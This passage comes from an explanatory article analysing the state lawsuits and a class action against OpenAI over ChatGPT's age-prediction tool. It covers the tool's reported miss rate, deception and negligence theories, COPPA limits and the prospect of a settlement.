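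Penalties can still be very large, depending on how a court counts violations. Florida allows up to $10,000 per violation, so the maximum would be $1 million if a court counted 100 misleading posts and $1 billion if it counted 100,000 misled families.

### How age prediction can help either side

OpenAI responded to Florida's accusations in a statement published by KRDO, a Colorado television station, which listed "an age prediction tool" among the company's protections for minors. OpenAI said it places users in the more protective version of ChatGPT when it is not confident about their age.

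Age prediction is a good answer to the charge that ChatGPT has no gatekeeping. It also suggests that OpenAI was trying to protect minors, which could help the company argue that any violation was not willful. A judge might also see less need to order new safeguards if the existing ones work reasonably well.

OpenAI's promise to use the teen version whenever it is unsure of someone's age is a specific claim about how the product works, so states can test whether it is true. A court may dismiss a vaguer phrase, such as "safety is core to our mission," as ordinary promotion.

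The reported 12% miss rate doesn't prove the claim false, because software can make a wrong prediction with high confidence. If a 16-year-old has two years of adult-looking history, OpenAI could honestly believe the user is an adult. That belief is much harder to explain when the account is a week old and its user has said they are 13. The institute's test is therefore better evidence for Oregon than the 12% rate, even though it covered only a few accounts.

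OpenAI can also point to its warnings, such as its admission that age prediction is "not perfect". A parent who read these warnings would not expect the software to find every teenager. But many parents won't read them, and a warning on a help page doesn't necessarily correct a misleading impression from an advertisement. "Not perfect" is also vague, since it could describe software that misses 1% of minors or 40%.

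Publishing its actual error rates would better protect OpenAI against deception claims, because a company that discloses that it misses 12% of minors is hard to accuse of hiding the problem. The same figures could hurt OpenAI in a negligence case, where a family could argue that a careful company would not have accepted so many errors.

A state could also argue that age prediction came too late. In most countries, ChatGPT relied on self-declared age for more than three years, and the January 2026 launch suggests that OpenAI could have done more. American courts generally don't accept a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence, partly because doing so would discourage companies from making improvements. They may allow such evidence for other purposes, such as showing that the improvement was feasible if the company denies it.

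A company could reduce its risk of a deception claim by promising less about age checks, but it could still face Florida's other argument, that it lets children use a dangerous product without checking their ages.

### The class action over children's data

On October 13, the day before the eight states sued, a mother and her two children brought a proposed class action against OpenAI in federal court in Northern California. The case, *Doe v. OpenAI*, concerns how the company acquired children's data. A judge must still decide whether the family can represent other children.

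Bernard and Hendrix don't report that the plaintiffs use age prediction as evidence that OpenAI knew certain users were children. Age prediction could become important evidence if OpenAI has to hand over its records. A record showing that the software had flagged a child's account while OpenAI kept collecting data as before would be far more specific than the press reports Florida relies on.

But COPPA requires showing that a child was under 13, which a flag would not do. Families also can't sue under COPPA, which only government authorities can enforce, but they can bring state-law claims over the same conduct. The federal appeals court that covers California confirmed this in *Jones v. Google* (2023).

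Age prediction might also help identify the children in the class, since many of them gave false birth dates. However, a list of flagged accounts would include adults flagged by mistake and leave out minors the system missed.

OpenAI may therefore have to defend age prediction as a serious safeguard in the state cases while arguing in the data case that flagging a user as under 18 doesn't amount to knowing the user's age. These positions are compatible, because a prediction can justify limiting someone's content without proving their age. But OpenAI's opponents in each case could quote what it argued in the other.

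### OpenAI's response and the state of the cases

OpenAI's public responses to the later suits were more general than its response to Florida. After the eight states sued, it said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri cited parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model behavior, and said OpenAI supports industry-wide policies. The company did not immediately comment on the Texas or Oregon suits. OpenAI did not address the institute's test of age prediction in any of these statements.

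No rulings on the states' claims had been reported by early December 2026. Because the states sued separately, one judge could find a safety claim deceptive while another dismissed the same claim as too vague. More suits may follow, since Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described an earlier Kentucky complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own laws.

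A settlement could end many of these cases at once. In August, Meta settled claims by nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The states could seek a similar agreement with OpenAI without first winning a trial, and it could require the company to publish the error rates of age prediction or even keep them below a set maximum.
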